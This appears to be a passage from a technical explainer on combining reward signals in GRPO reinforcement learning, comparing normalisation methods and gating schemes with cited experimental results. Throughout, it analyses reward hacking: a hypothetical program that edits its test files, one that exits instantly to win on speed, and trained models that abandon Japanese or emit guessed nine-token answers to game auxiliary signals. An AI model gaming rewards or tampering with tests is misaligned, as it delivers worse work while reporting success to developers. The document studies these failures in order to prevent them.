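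Among the six programs, tests passed and speed have a correlation of −0.48, because the fastest program does nothing and the slowest one works. The bracket for tests is 0.385 − 1.33 × 0.48, or about −0.25. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation of 1.19 gives a correlation of −0.21 between tests passed and the reward. For speed, the correlation with the reward is +0.96. On balance, training on this group would push the model to pass fewer tests, even though the reward gives tests a positive weight.

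A large effective weight is a problem when nobody chose the exchange rate behind it, but it can also be what the developer wants. A developer who would give up one test in ten to save 200 ms should set the weight on time at 0.0005 per millisecond, which gives an effective weight of 0.066. If programs in another group differed by several seconds, time would dominate there, as it should at that exchange rate.

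Dividing by $\sigma$ scales all signals in a group equally, so the ratio between any two stays the same. Ichihara and colleagues obtain the same correlations for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division. But the division does change how much each group counts relative to the others. Suppose readability has a weight of 0.1, tests have a weight of 1, and every program in a group passes all its tests. Only readability varies, so the reward's standard deviation is 0.1 times that of readability, and the 0.1 cancels. The advantages are the same as they would be with a weight of 1 or 100. As the model improves and more groups pass everything, a signal meant as a tie-breaker drives more of the updates, with full-sized advantages. Without the division, those advantages would stay at a tenth of the size that a weight of 1 would give.

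### Different outcomes with the same advantage

Adding the signals before normalising can also give different results the same advantages. Liu and colleagues use the smallest possible case, two rollouts scored on two pass/fail checks, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are −1 and +1 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (Liu and colleagues divide by G−1 when computing the standard deviation, so they get −0.71 and +0.71 in all three cases.) A rollout that passes both checks when the other passes neither is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that passes one more check than the other.

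If GRPO normalises each signal first and then adds the results, totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2, while totals of 0 and 1, or 1 and 2, still give −1 and +1. Skipping the division by $\sigma$ has a similar effect in this small case. A lead of one check gives −0.5 and +0.5, and a lead of two gives −1 and +1. Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of rollouts or signals grows. They find that skipping the division produces only slightly more than ordinary GRPO, while separate normalisation produces many more.

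Normalising two equally weighted signals separately still gives zero advantages when every rollout has the same total, although they expect non-zero advantages in one such example. In it, three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on the first signal and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage. Separate normalisation gives 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first signal and the exact opposites on the second, which also add up to zero for each rollout. This always happens when the totals are equal, because a rollout that scores higher on one signal must score lower on the other by the same amount.

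*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to scores with many levels. If the other rollouts in a group are fixed, a rollout's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total reward.

In the paper's example, one rollout in a group of three scores 0.20 and 0.85 on two signals, and another scores 0.82 and 0.18. GRPO gives the third rollout an advantage of +1.37 whether it scores 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.3 and 0.9. Normalising each signal separately gives it +0.34 in the first case and +0.27 in the second.

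GRPO gives two rollouts in a group the same advantage when their weighted totals are equal, even if their individual rewards differ. This loses nothing if the weights express what the developer wants, because the two rollouts are then equally good. Normalising each reward separately still produces a weighted sum within any one group, with $w_k/\sigma_k$ in place of $w_k$, so it treats a different set of outcomes as equal.

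### Normalising each signal separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA published in January 2026, has three steps:

1. For each signal, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the signal's weight and add them up for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

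The last step keeps the size of the update steady. The sum of four uncorrelated z-scores has a standard deviation of 2, so without this step, going from one signal to four would double the typical advantage. The step divides the advantages in every group in the batch by the same number, so a lead on two checks still counts twice as much as a lead on one. Some of the runs without this step failed to converge.

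MO-GRPO, the earlier method of Ichihara and colleagues, uses the first two steps with equal weights. They show that uncorrelated signals then all have the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ signals, whatever their spreads. Changing a signal's unit, such as from seconds to milliseconds, or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the advantage.

The table compares the two orders of calculation for the six programs, using tests and time only. The last column leaves out GDPO's batch step.

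| Program | Tests passed | Running time | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 400 ms | −2.14 | −1.40 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 120 ms | +0.20 | +0.71 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 90 ms | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 60 ms | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| E | 0 of 10 | 5 ms | +0.33 | −1.03 |
| F | 10 of 10 | 20 ms | +1.04 | +1.46 |

Tests and speed now have the same correlation with the advantage, +0.51. The model would learn to write fewer programs like D and E and more like B. Training would still penalise A more than the empty program, and F, which edited its tests, still ranks highest.

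### Results on tool calling

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call external software tools. Training took 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. One reward signal was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured how well the names and parameters of the tool calls matched the reference. The figures are averages over five runs, measured on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark.

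| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO does better on both models, though by less on the larger one. The benchmark averages don't show how much the five runs varied, so a 0.6-point gap in format is hard to judge.

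The 0% is more striking, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. Effective weights may also explain it. Within a group, the format signal has a spread of at most 0.5, while the correctness signal's spread can reach 3. When all tool calls in a group score the same and only the format varies, dividing by $\sigma$ scales the format signal up to a spread of 1. Without the division, the format signal stays small and is outweighed by groups with large differences in correctness. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

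*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with training data from the same source and eight rollouts per prompt. On 80 test prompts, the 1.5B model produced the correct format only four times (5.0%) after GRPO and seven times (8.8%) after GDPO. The 3B model reached 97.5% with both methods. The two teams tested on different prompts, but the difference between their GRPO results on the 1.5B model, 76% and 5%, is far larger than any difference between GRPO and GDPO.

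Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to how rarely the format signal varied. If none of the rollouts for a prompt has the right format, all of them score 0, and normalisation can't create a preference among them. The correctness score differs in almost every group, so it dominates over a whole batch even after normalisation. Giving format a weight of 0.9 and correctness 0.1 raised the 1.5B model's rate of correct format to 97.5% without lowering its correctness score. They also trained one model per signal and merged them, but on these two measures the merged model did no better than the one trained with the 0.9 format weight.

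GDPO's advantage was mixed when Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on coding problems with three signals: the share of tests passed, whether the code ran without errors, and a length limit that counted only for correct programs. On Codeforces, one of the four test sets, GRPO passed 69.5% of test cases and GDPO passed 69.4%. GDPO exceeded the length limit less often (13.6% against 16.9%) and produced slightly fewer programs with errors.

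### Results on translation and image captions

The clearest failure of adding signals before normalising them is in translation. Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one signal for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more within groups. Under GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually Japanese altogether. It answered in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99 in one example. A language model judge preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, against 68.8% for the model trained with MO-GRPO.

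The same thing happened with Chinese, where 68.7% of GRPO's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty to the readability score for text in the wrong language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from a readability score that rewarded English, and separate normalisation limited how far the model could exploit it.

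A third experiment, on following general instructions, combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a signal that rewarded answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost where they had been before training. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting goals, but a developer who cared more about quality than length might think the training achieved nothing. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when some goals matter more than others or some signals are less reliable.

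Ye and colleagues, at Apple, found that the method of normalisation had a large effect in image captioning. They trained a 3B model on a reward that gave equal weight to three signals: the share of a caption's statements that were correct, the share of a reference caption's content that it covered, and a judge's rating of the language. When they normalised each signal separately, the model's score on DCScore, a benchmark for correct and complete captions, rose from 43.3 to 52.0. When they added the signals before normalising, the score fell to 38.0, and the average caption shrank from 131 to 96 tokens or words.

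They attribute the drop to merged reward combinations, but another of their tests suggests that the balance between signals was the cause. With separate normalisation and no length rule, the model scored 39.0 and its captions shrank to an average length of 81. Short captions contain fewer mistakes, so in both failures correctness seems to have outweighed coverage during training. Knowing the spreads of the three signals would help to settle which explanation is right. A weighted sum with weights adjusted for those spreads would also have been a fairer comparison than one with equal weights.

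### Noise and rare violations

Spread measures how much a signal varies, but not whether the variation matters. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, a program chose among 50 options and received three noisy readings of each option's value. The signal with the largest spread was mostly noise, so dividing it by its spread helped. Dividing by spread hurts when a signal barely varies and the little variation it has is noise.

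Suppose four programs take 100.1, 99.9, 100.2 and 99.8 ms. The first three pass all their tests and the fourth fails them all. The standard deviation of the times is 0.16 ms, so the third program, which is 0.2 ms slower than average, gets a z-score of −1.26 for speed. It gets +0.58 for its tests, for a total of −0.69. The fourth gets −1.73 for its tests and +1.26 for speed, for a total of −0.47. Training would move the model further away from the correct program than from the failing one because of a 0.4 ms difference that is probably meaningless.

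The small constant that guards against division by zero doesn't solve this. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim and colleagues add such a constant to each signal's standard deviation, but a value of one-millionth would make no difference to the four programs. A constant chosen in the signal's own unit would make a difference, since adding 5 ms shrinks the score for the 0.2 ms lag to −0.04.

Normalising each signal within a group of rollouts removes the difference in severity between rare violations. If one rollout in eight breaks a rule and gets a penalty of 1, the signal has a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331, so that rollout's z-score is −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. A penalty of 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator by 100, so the z-score is still −2.65. A stray debugging message and a deleted test file would therefore get the same z-score if each were the only violation of its kind in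 the group.

The score depends instead on how common the violation is. If a share $p$ of the rollouts commits it, each of those rollouts scores $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is −2.65 when one rollout in eight commits the violation, −1 when half do and −0.38 when seven in eight do. The penalty per violating rollout is therefore weakest when nearly all rollouts commit the violation, which is when the model most needs correction.

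The exchange rate between signals also changes from group to group, as it does when signals are scaled by the group's range. With equal weights on the normalised signals, passing one more test in ten is worth 35 ms of running time among the six programs. Without program A, the spread of the running times falls from 133 to 43 ms, and the same test is worth 11 ms.

### A series of failed runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes four unsuccessful attempts to normalise reward signals separately when training a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The five signals measured the match with the reference answer, whether the sources supported the answer, search cost, redundant searches and unwanted actions. Verma calls the method GDPO too, but notes that it is his own version, not NVIDIA's.

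The first run failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. None did as well as an earlier run that added the signals first and gave credit for good behaviour only in proportion to correctness. The number of search steps per question jumped about 15 training steps before the reward fell, which was an early sign of trouble.

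Verma blames both correlation between the signals and dilution of the correctness signal. Dilution fits the arithmetic better, since with five uncorrelated signals at equal weight, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance of the advantage. By the formula above, correlated signals strengthen each other unless they move in opposite directions, as a reward for well-supported answers and a penalty for the searches they require would.

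These runs are weak evidence against the method in general because they come from one practitioner and one task, the third run ended for a technical reason, and the book gives no best scores for the first two. They do show what can happen when a developer gives four auxiliary signals as much weight as the primary one.

### Measuring the spread once

Weights still affect the balance between rewards when each reward is normalised separately. When Kim and colleagues raised the weight on readability from zero while keeping faithfulness at 1, their music programs became more readable and less faithful to the notes. They settled on 0.5. However, that weight makes one standard deviation of readability count half as much as one standard deviation of faithfulness, and the size of those standard deviations differs from prompt to prompt.

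Taking the mean and spread from a fixed reference set avoids this. Ichihara and colleagues tried it on the Japanese translation task, using values from an older set of texts. The model didn't exploit the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. The method requires an extra pass over the data before training, and they warn that learning can become unstable if the reference texts differ too much from the training texts.

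With the spreads fixed at 0.385 and 133 ms, one test in ten is worth 35 ms in every group, whether or not the group contains a program as slow as A. A developer who would accept an extra 200 ms to pass that test can set the weight on normalised time to about one-sixth of the weight on normalised tests.

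## When a weighted sum rewards the wrong behaviour

A weighted sum can train a model to do the wrong thing even when the developer has chosen the exchange rates between signals carefully and kept the spread of each signal fixed. A high score on one signal can make up for an unacceptable failure on another. Training can settle on raising whichever signal is easiest to raise, even if the developer cares more about a different one. Some balanced results never get the highest total, whatever the weights. These problems need different remedies, and a reward that prevents one can still have another.

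### Good scores that make up for a failure

A weighted sum is designed to let a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another, which is how the empty program E scored higher than B at equal weights even though B passes every test. This is harmful when the developer wouldn't accept the trade at any exchange rate between the signals.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), on training a model to reason in Cantonese, uses a reward that blocks compensation in one place and allows it in another:

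$$R = m \times g \times (0.5\,t + 0.5\,a)$$

Here $t$ is the task score, and $a$ is the average of three auxiliary scores for answer length, reasoning length and signs of step-by-step reasoning. The format check $g$ is 1 if the output begins with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the language and script. Because $g$ and $m$ multiply everything else, a correct answer in the wrong format gets a reward of zero.

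The signals inside the brackets can still compensate for one another. If $t$ is 0 or 1, a wrong answer with full marks on the auxiliary scores earns 0.5, the same as a correct answer that scores zero on all of them. All three auxiliary scores concern form, and text of the right length is easier to produce than a correct solution.

The damage from compensation also depends on how hard the task is. With the weights from stated exchange rates (0.714 for tests and 0.143 each for speed and readability), E earned 0.28. On a harder task, an honest attempt might pass two of ten tests in 300 ms with a readability rating of 3, which earns 0.25. If the other attempts in the group score about the same, E gets the highest reward and the model learns to write programs that exit at once.

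### Compromises that no weights select

Suppose a model can write three kinds of answer, scored on correctness and readability. One is correct but unreadable (1, 0), one is readable but wrong (0, 1), and one is balanced (0.45, 0.45). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their rewards are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ must be at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never gets the highest reward.

Optimisation researchers call such a result *unsupported*. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that any alternative that improves on it in one respect is worse in another, yet no weighted sum selects it. Program D is an example if we leave out F and compare only tests and running time. D is 30 ms faster than C but fails five more tests, so it beats C only if a passed test is worth less than 6 ms. It passes four more tests than E but takes 55 ms longer, so it beats E only if a passed test is worth more than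 13.75 ms. No exchange rate meets both conditions. The developer doesn't need D, but a weighted sum can fail to select a compromise that the developer does want for the same reason.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) tested several formulas on a smooth range of possible designs with this property. As the weights changed, the design selected by the weighted sum jumped from one extreme to the other, while other kinds of formula also selected designs in between. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes weighted sums as problematic when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance.

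A language model, however, can vary its answers. If it writes the correct but unreadable answer half the time and the readable but wrong one the other half, its scores average (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.45, 0.45) on both signals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that when a model may choose at random among behaviours, weighted sums can find every combination of average scores that no other combination beats on all signals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes how to build such mixtures by choosing among a few fixed behaviours with set probabilities. But the weighted sum doesn't determine the proportions. In this example, every mixture of the two extremes gets a reward of 0.5 at equal weights, and any other weights give one extreme the highest reward.

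A good average does not help someone who reads only one answer, because that answer will be either unreadable or wrong. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, study situations where usefulness has to be judged for each outcome before averaging. If an answer is only as useful as its lower score, both extremes and every mixture of them average 0, while the balanced answer is worth 0.45. The missing compromise therefore matters only when each answer has to be balanced. Using the minimum of the two scores as the reward would rank the balanced answer first, although a minimum can fail during training for a different reason.

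### How the easiest signal takes over

Takeover develops over many updates, unlike compensation, which affects how a single attempt scores. It happens because a model can raise its average reward by switching to whatever succeeds most reliably. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses takeover using a small model of training with a primary pass/fail signal, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity.

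The learner chooses among three behaviours. A *shortcut* always earns the auxiliary signal and happens to be correct with probability $\eta$. An *honest attempt* earns both signals with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns either the primary signal alone, with probability $\rho$, or nothing. The third behaviour always earns nothing.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, so that honest attempts are correct 91% of the time and shortcuts 10% of the time. If the reward is the average of the two signals, an honest attempt earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505 on average. A shortcut earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The shortcut wins because it never comes away with nothing. In general, its lead is

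$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\times(\text{reward for one signal} - \text{reward for none}).$$

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then moves towards using the shortcut every time, even if honest attempts are far more common at the start. The theorem covers every reward that treats the two signals alike, gives more for one signal than for none, and gives no less for both than for one. It requires only that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and that every behaviour has some chance of occurring at the start. The proof uses the fact that a higher reward never brings a lower advantage when the rest of the group is fixed, so the shortcut has the higher average advantage. The behaviour that earns nothing disappears, and the shortcut then becomes more common relative to honest attempts, with each increase making it more frequent in later groups.

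Performance can rise early in training and fall later. In one simulation, honest attempts initially made up 45% of behaviour and shortcuts 5%. Honest attempts became more common at first, before the shortcut took over. Performance on the true goal, which gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, rose and then fell towards 0.19. Honest attempts alone would have scored 0.83. The takeover can be very slow, needing about 10,000 simulated GRPO updates in this case and a million in another, so a real run might end before the problem appeared.

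Whether this is a failure depends on how much the developer values brevity relative to correctness. If the developer values them equally, the shortcut is the better choice in the example and the sum correctly rewards it. With $\rho$ at 0.9, the takeover is a failure if the developer values brevity less than 0.9 times as much as correctness.

### Why a small weight does not protect

Giving brevity a smaller weight works in the two-signal model if GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation. Training then favours honest attempts whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below $\rho$.

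Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight in any group where only brevity varies, as it did for readability among programs that all pass their tests. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, and one of them is short. The short answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.001, just as a lone violation among eight got −2.65 whatever the penalty. Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. If 5% of a model's attempts are correct on average, at least 66% of its groups of eight will have none.

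For signals that never occur together ($\eta = 0$), Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be before the shortcut wins. The table gives this limit as a fraction of the primary weight. A limit of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that the shortcut won at every fraction tested, down to 0.001.

| Success rate of honest attempts | No division by σ | GRPO, starting with mostly honest attempts | GRPO, starting with mostly shortcuts |
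|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

At a success rate of 0.2, GRPO favoured the shortcut at every fraction tested, even when it started with mostly honest attempts. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems under a single weight, so that weight has to be safe for the hardest ones.

### Credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

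Li and colleagues propose a gate that pays the auxiliary reward only if the primary signal is satisfied (other forms of gate are discussed later). With $P$ for the primary signal and $A$ for the auxiliary one, the reward is

$$r = P \times \frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short answer 1. For several auxiliary signals, each adds its own $\lambda_k A_k$ to the numerator and $\lambda_k$ to the denominator.

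A short wrong answer now has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. In the group of eight wrong answers, every reward is 0, so the group has no effect. A proof for the two-signal model shows that GRPO settles on honest attempts from any starting point and for any positive $\lambda$, if $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$.

The full method, Trust-Anchored Gating, also chooses which signal to use as the gate. It briefly trains a copy of the model on each signal alone and picks the signal that changes the model least, on the assumption that shortcuts look very unlike the model's normal output. In the main experiments, it always picked correctness. A developer who already knows which signal is primary can skip this step. A small change in the model also doesn't guarantee that the signal measures what the developer wants.

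### Results on maths problems

Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 500 steps on hard problems from the Big-Math collection, with answers limited to 512 tokens. The primary signal was 1 if the final answer matched the reference, and the auxiliary signal was 1 if the answer had fewer than 200 tokens. They then tested the models on 1,498 other problems, with four attempts at each. *Pass@4* is the share of problems solved in at least one attempt. The table shows the results for the 4B model.

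| Reward or method | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Plain sum, no division by σ | 0.212 | 9 | 19.6% |
| Each signal normalised separately | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Minimum of the two signals | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
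| Lagrangian penalty | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Brevity only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The nine-token answers consist of a fixed phrase and a guessed number. The untrained model has an even lower pass@4, but its answers average 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off.

The minimum fails even though it stops a good score on one signal from making up for a bad score on another. It gives no reward to a short wrong answer, but it also gives none to a long correct one. Working a problem out at length therefore gets no more reward than answering wrongly, and a lucky guess is the easiest way to get any. The minimum gives full reward only to answers that are both correct and short, yet the model trained with the gated reward produced such answers more often (33.2% against 20.5%).

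The Lagrangian penalty, discussed later, adjusts the weight on brevity during training. Once more than half the answers were short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps. The reward was then correctness alone, yet the model kept guessing, presumably because it no longer wrote enough full solutions for training to reinforce. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't help either, because it still collapsed into guessing under a weak penalty and barely learned under a strong one.

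Compared with training on correctness alone, training with the gate made answers 44% shorter on the 4B model and 33% shorter on the 1.7B model, but lowered pass@4 by 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. On the smaller model, the share of answers that were both short and wrong rose from about 7% to 39%, although such answers received no reward. A model can't reliably predict which of its answers will be correct, so training it to shorten the correct ones probably shortens the others too. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference. With values of $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4, between 25% and 28% of the smaller model's attempts were correct, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

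### When a small weight held

In another test, the auxiliary signal rewarded negative final answers, as a faulty grader might. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a correct answer can rarely earn both rewards. With the plain sum, both models gave negative answers nearly every time, and pass@4 fell to 0.03 and 0.04.

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked on the 4B model, which reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from rewarding correctness alone. The same weights failed on the 1.7B model, where pass@4 was 0.040 and 99.9% of answers were negative. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and smaller weights only delayed the collapse. The larger model learned to solve more problems, which fits the theory, but both models started with very low accuracy. The outcome may have depended on whether correct answers became common before negative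 ones did.

Results on other models were less uniform. When Li and colleagues rewarded Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters for answers under 128 tokens, some of the ungated methods still got 55–62% of attempts correct by fitting the reasoning into the limit. The gated reward got 66% and 63%, and training on correctness alone got 77% on both models. With a plain sum of correctness and brevity rewards, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters collapsed to nine-token answers early in training, then partly recovered. It ended at 58% correct, compared with 66% with the gate. When the auxiliary signal rewarded negative answers, the plain sum kept up with training on correctness alone for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 4%.

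### Results on programs

The coding experiments closely resemble the six-program example. The primary signal was 1 if a program passed all its tests, and the auxiliary signal was 1 if it ran in less than 60 ms. Li and colleagues added a test with a large input to each problem and kept only problems where a human solution took at least 10 ms on that test. This left 3,741 problems for training and 185 for evaluation.

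On the 4B model, the plain sum cut the mean running time from 486 to 63 ms compared with training on correctness alone, but pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.595, the mean running time was 434 ms, and the share of programs that were correct and faster than the human solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. On the 1.7B model, this share didn't improve (10.3% without the speed reward and 9.9% with the gate), although the programs ran somewhat faster on average.

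They then lowered the limit to 3 ms, which no correct program could meet. With the plain sum, 91% of the 4B model's programs and 98% of the 1.7B model's exited within 3 ms, much like program E. The 1.7B model's pass@4 was zero with the plain sum and 0.335 with the gate, slightly above the 0.325 with a reward for correctness alone.

### How far the results carry over

All the auxiliary signals in these experiments were artificial pass/fail checks, chosen because a model can pass them without doing the task. The theorem covers two such signals and describes only the average update, leaving out the randomness of real training. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat its results.

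Takeover does occur with more realistic signals. In the Japanese translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, the Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 as it stopped writing Japanese, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The sum of the two rose from 1.32 to 1.50, so the model earned a higher reward for worse behaviour. Normalising the signals separately prevented this, but the same method failed in Li and colleagues' tests. One possible reason for the difference is that translation accuracy was a graded score, which can differ even among poor translations, whereas a pass/fail check gives every wrong answer the same score.

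### A search agent that scored higher and answered worse

Verma reports a similar failure in the model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Before trying to normalise the five signals separately, he combined them in a plain weighted sum, with penalties for search cost, repeated queries and invalid actions.

At step 500, the model's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The retrieved text supported about 88% of the answers, and the model made about one search per question, so it was being rewarded for supported answers and few searches while getting fewer answers right. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so he concluded that the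 form of the reward caused the collapses.

He then made the other four signals depend on correctness through a smooth gate:

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F) \times B$$

$F$ is the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. $B$ is the weighted total of the other four signals, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a nearly correct answer gets part of the credit for good searching.

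Verma also argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but this shouldn't matter in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. Since $B$ includes the penalties, the gate removes them too when an answer is completely wrong, so the model earns 0 whether it searched once or ten times. If nearly every F1 score is zero, the gate blocks almost all the behavioural signals. In that case, Verma recommends starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier problems.

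The evidence for the gate is uneven. A later run without it "survives but worse", which is milder than the original collapse. Of the tests that removed one signal at a time, the one without credit for supported answers ran out of memory near step 618, the one without the search penalty stopped near step 250, and the one without the penalty for repeated queries hadn't started. A run trained on F1 alone searched excessively and collapsed around step 600, whereas Li and colleagues had a stable baseline trained on correctness alone.

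The measurements are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in exact matches, so the fall is convincing only if the same evaluation produced both of the scores being compared. The book also says the model learned to search a lot, which doesn't fit the figure of about one search per question. The case is a plausible example of takeover, but it is much weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

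### When a weighted sum is adequate

A weighted sum works well when the signals are about equally hard to earn, the developer is willing to trade one for another, and no failure on them is disqualifying. Speed and readability meet these conditions among programs that pass every test, because improving either takes some work and a slow or untidy program is still usable. At the exchange rates stated earlier, 100 ms is worth one readability point. B is 280 ms faster than A and one point less readable, so a developer who accepts those rates should consider B better by the equivalent of 1.8 readability points.

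Tests and speed are less suitable for a weighted sum, because a program can earn the speed reward by exiting at once, which is much easier than solving the task. In Li and colleagues' calculations for two signals that never occur together, however, any auxiliary weight below the primary one was safe if honest attempts succeeded at least 75% of the time. The same weights can therefore work for a model that solves most of its training problems and fail when the developer moves on to harder ones.

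## Writing a hard failure condition into the reward

No choice of weights can rank F, the program that edited its tests, below A, B or D, so the developer needs a rule outside the weighted sum that determines whether the sum applies.

### Seven forms of the rule

Let $v$ be 1 if a program did not edit the test files and 0 if it did. $T$, $U$ and $Q$ are the scores from 0 to 1 for tests, speed and readability, and $S = 0.714\,T + 0.143\,U + 0.143\,Q$ is their weighted sum, with weights from the stated exchange rates. In the conditional bonus, $c$ is 1 if $v = 1$ and the program passes at least nine tests, and 0 otherwise.

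| Form | Reward | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum alone | S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Multiplication by 0 or 1 | v × S | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Veto to a floor of −1 | S if v = 1, otherwise −1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.28 | −1 |
| Conditional bonus | 0.714 T + c × 0.143 (U + Q) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 |
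| Minimum | smallest of v, T, U, Q | 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict priority | v × (10 T + U) / 11 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | S − (1 − v) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Ending the episode | whatever the attempt earned before the violation | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0 |

Multiplication is enough to make training discourage F, whose GRPO advantage drops from +1.02 to −1.70. A veto also does this, but lets the developer choose the reward for a violation. With a penalty, F's good scores still count, so its reward falls below that of E, the program that exits immediately, only if the penalty exceeds 0.67.

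The conditional bonus preserves the order of importance among legitimate signals. Liu and colleagues write it as a rule that keeps signal $k$ if signal $l$ reaches a threshold and otherwise sets signal $k$ to zero. Under this rule, E earns nothing for speed and readability, but F keeps 0.71 for its faked test results because the rule withholds only the bonus. Li and colleagues' brevity gate is a version of this rule, scaled so that the highest reward is 1.

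A is correct but slow, so its speed score is zero, and the minimum gives it the same reward as the empty program and the program that tampered.

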